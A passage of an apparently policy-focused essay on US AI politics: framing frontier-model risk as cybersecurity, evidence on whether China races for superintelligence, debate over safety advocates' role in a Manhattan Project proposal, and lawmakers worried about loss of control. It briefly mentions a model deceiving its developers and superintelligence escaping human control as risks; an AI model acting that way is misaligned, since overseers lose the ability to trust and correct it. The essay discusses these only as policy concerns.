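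An official who thinks of AI risk only as hacking may also miss other kinds of misuse. An article on Lawfare, the legal site, argues that the next shock like Mythos may come from biology. Mythos became good at hacking because Anthropic had trained it to be a good software engineer, and the leading companies also want their models to be good at biological research. A government prepared only for hacking might then overreact, or have no choice but to accept the new danger.

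Kristoffersen and co-author Mailyn Fidler warned Congress that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning. They welcomed its new interest in frontier models, but the bills would put different parties in charge: the homeland security secretary, the companies, or the Commerce Department with independent auditors.

Calling all these risks cybersecurity can make choosing an agency to handle them look easier than it is. If a dangerous model is a cyber threat, an agency that deals with cyber threats is the obvious choice. Legislators may then never ask whether that agency can tell if a model is deceiving its developers, or who outside the government could check its decisions.

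### What China appears to want

Officials who believe America is in an AI race with China often combine two claims: that China is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence before America, and that Chinese developers could get there first, whatever their government intends. The evidence for the second claim is much better.

China's published policy is mostly about using AI. The State Council launched its AI+ Initiative in August 2025 to spread AI through industry, science, public services and government, with targets for how widely people use it. The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) continues the initiative. *Two Loops*, published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in March 2026, described a similar strategy, in which open models make it cheap to put AI into Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots, and the country's strength in manufacturing in turn helps its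 AI industry.

If *Two Loops* is right, America could build the world's most capable model and still fall behind in the factories. This is a different contest from the one the commission had wanted a Manhattan Project to win sixteen months earlier, but the commission still thought the outcome would shape the balance of power for decades.

The bluntest case against the first claim is "The most dangerous fiction", a book chapter by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote "When the Chips are Down". He argues that the story that China is racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does find it plausible, in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that AI will at some point let a leading country make its advantage permanent, but he doubts that China is racing to do that.

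Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, largely agree. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the race for nuclear weapons, and no obvious sign in China's public statements or actions that it wants to beat America to superintelligence. They note that even Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race, since it agreed to sell China the H200 chip. They warn that American talk of a race could provoke China into one, and they think the worst danger would be superintelligence escaping human control.

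The contrary evidence has grown stronger since Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote. A Commerce Department analysis in the spring of 2026 put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. In July a new version of Moonshot's Kimi was "just about as good" as American models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, had already said that AGI was the company's main objective.

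Policymakers also have reasons to distrust what Beijing says about safety. Melanie Hart of the Atlantic Council, a former State Department official, said that China had used its AI talks with the Biden administration mainly "to gather information about the United States". It often sent diplomats who knew little about the technology. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), which quotes Hart, also mentions Anthropic's accusation that Beijing had used Claude to automate part of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Hart still thought AI was dangerous enough that America should keep talking to China about it.

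Kimi and DeepSeek are good evidence that Chinese companies could catch up, but weaker evidence of a state plan to reach superintelligence, because a company would want a better model even if its government cared only about factories. Alibaba's statement is the most direct evidence of intent, but a company's goal is not necessarily the state's. Spying shows that Beijing will use AI against its rivals, which few people doubted. A secret programme is possible, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China does in public.

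Policy depends on whether both claims are true. The second alone is a reason against an American slowdown, since a Chinese company eight months behind could catch up during an eight-month pause. But a Manhattan Project for AGI makes most sense if China is already rushing to build AGI too. If China is mainly trying to put AI into factories, an American crash programme might push it into a race it had not entered.

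### Whether safety advocates share the blame

The call for a Manhattan Project horrified many safety advocates. One participant on a forum for effective altruists described spending the whole day crying and believed that the movement had helped bring about the proposal, citing Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published five months earlier, and earlier work by others. Another objected that Aschenbrenner had written the chapter on China himself, so the movement as a whole could hardly be responsible for it.

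A harsher critic said the outcome had been predictable. Safety advocates had spent years saying that superintelligence was coming soon and would be immensely powerful, so they should have expected some listeners to ignore the warning and try to build it first. Someone replied that the evidence suggested both claims were true, and asked whether advocates should have lied. If the critic was right, the China argument was not the root of the problem, because an advocate who never mentioned China could still have convinced a hawk that AGI was worth racing for.

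Others did blame the movement's position on China. One participant had heard rumours that important policy people close to Open Philanthropy basically agreed with Aschenbrenner about China, but thought they were only about 50 per cent likely to be true. Another thought the export controls were a declaration of hostility and enough by themselves to start an arms race.

One participant checked the commission's witness list for evidence. The only organisation on it with an obvious connection to effective altruism was CSET, which gave two pieces of testimony in a year when the commission heard 59 witnesses. On a quick reading, neither piece clearly called for a race. This gives the charge little support, though it doesn't rule out influence, because commissioners also read essays and talk to people in private.

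Kuiken, however, told Axios that he had put the idea "on the table", warning his fellow commissioners that China might surprise them at any time. Before joining the commission, he had spent two decades in Congress, part of that time as Senator Chuck Schumer's national security adviser, according to ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. Leland Miller, another commissioner, said in the same conversation that the commissioners set the agenda and the staff check whether the evidence supports it.

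The checking seems to have been light in this case. A journalist who went through the nearly 800-page report found that it mentioned AGI only where it recommended a race to build it. The report offered no evidence that China was racing to build AGI.

Kuiken may have got his ideas about AGI from Aschenbrenner's writing, from safety advocates who worked with Schumer's allies in the Senate, or from the companies that were openly trying to build it. "AGI seems to be the direction that everyone is headed," he told Axios. Advocates had helped make AGI a serious subject in Washington, and the commission probably benefited from that, but there is much weaker evidence that they persuaded the commission to favor a race to build it.

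The commission's record makes their influence look smaller still. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the commission's stance on China as generally hardline in *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*. A year after calling for the AGI project, the commission asked Congress for a large programme to keep America ahead in quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). No movement had spent a decade warning about losing control of quantum computers, so the commissioners evidently did not need such warnings to see an important technology as a race with China.

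### Officials who hold both concerns

Policymakers can believe in the AI race with China and still fear losing control of AI. Moran is the clearest example. Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on a committee devoted to rivalry with Beijing, told the June 2025 hearing that no country should release AI until people knew it was safe. Foster sponsored a bill to track chips sent abroad and wants a select committee on AI. The bipartisan caucus that formed in November 2026 named loss of control alongside threats to national security.

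Hawley shows that conservatives can also come to fear AI for reasons unrelated to China. The survey quotes him saying that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human nature, and a religious conservative can object to that goal in itself.

In September 2025 Ted Cruz argued that America should put beating China ahead of regulating AI safety, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). He expected the winner's values to dominate the technology. A year later he was negotiating a bill that would give American companies a duty to prevent catastrophic risks. He may have come to fear AI more, or wanted a federal law that overrode the states' rules. Either way, his views on China had not stopped him from discussing limits on American developers.

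Officials' beliefs about AI risk matter most when safety would reduce America's lead. Speaker Mike Johnson put the lead first when he ruled out a moratorium, and Bessent's reasoning suggests he would too. Moran, by contrast, has proposed letting a cabinet secretary shut down an American model. Most members of Congress have not had to choose, because neither Moran's bill nor the one Cruz was negotiating has reached a floor vote.
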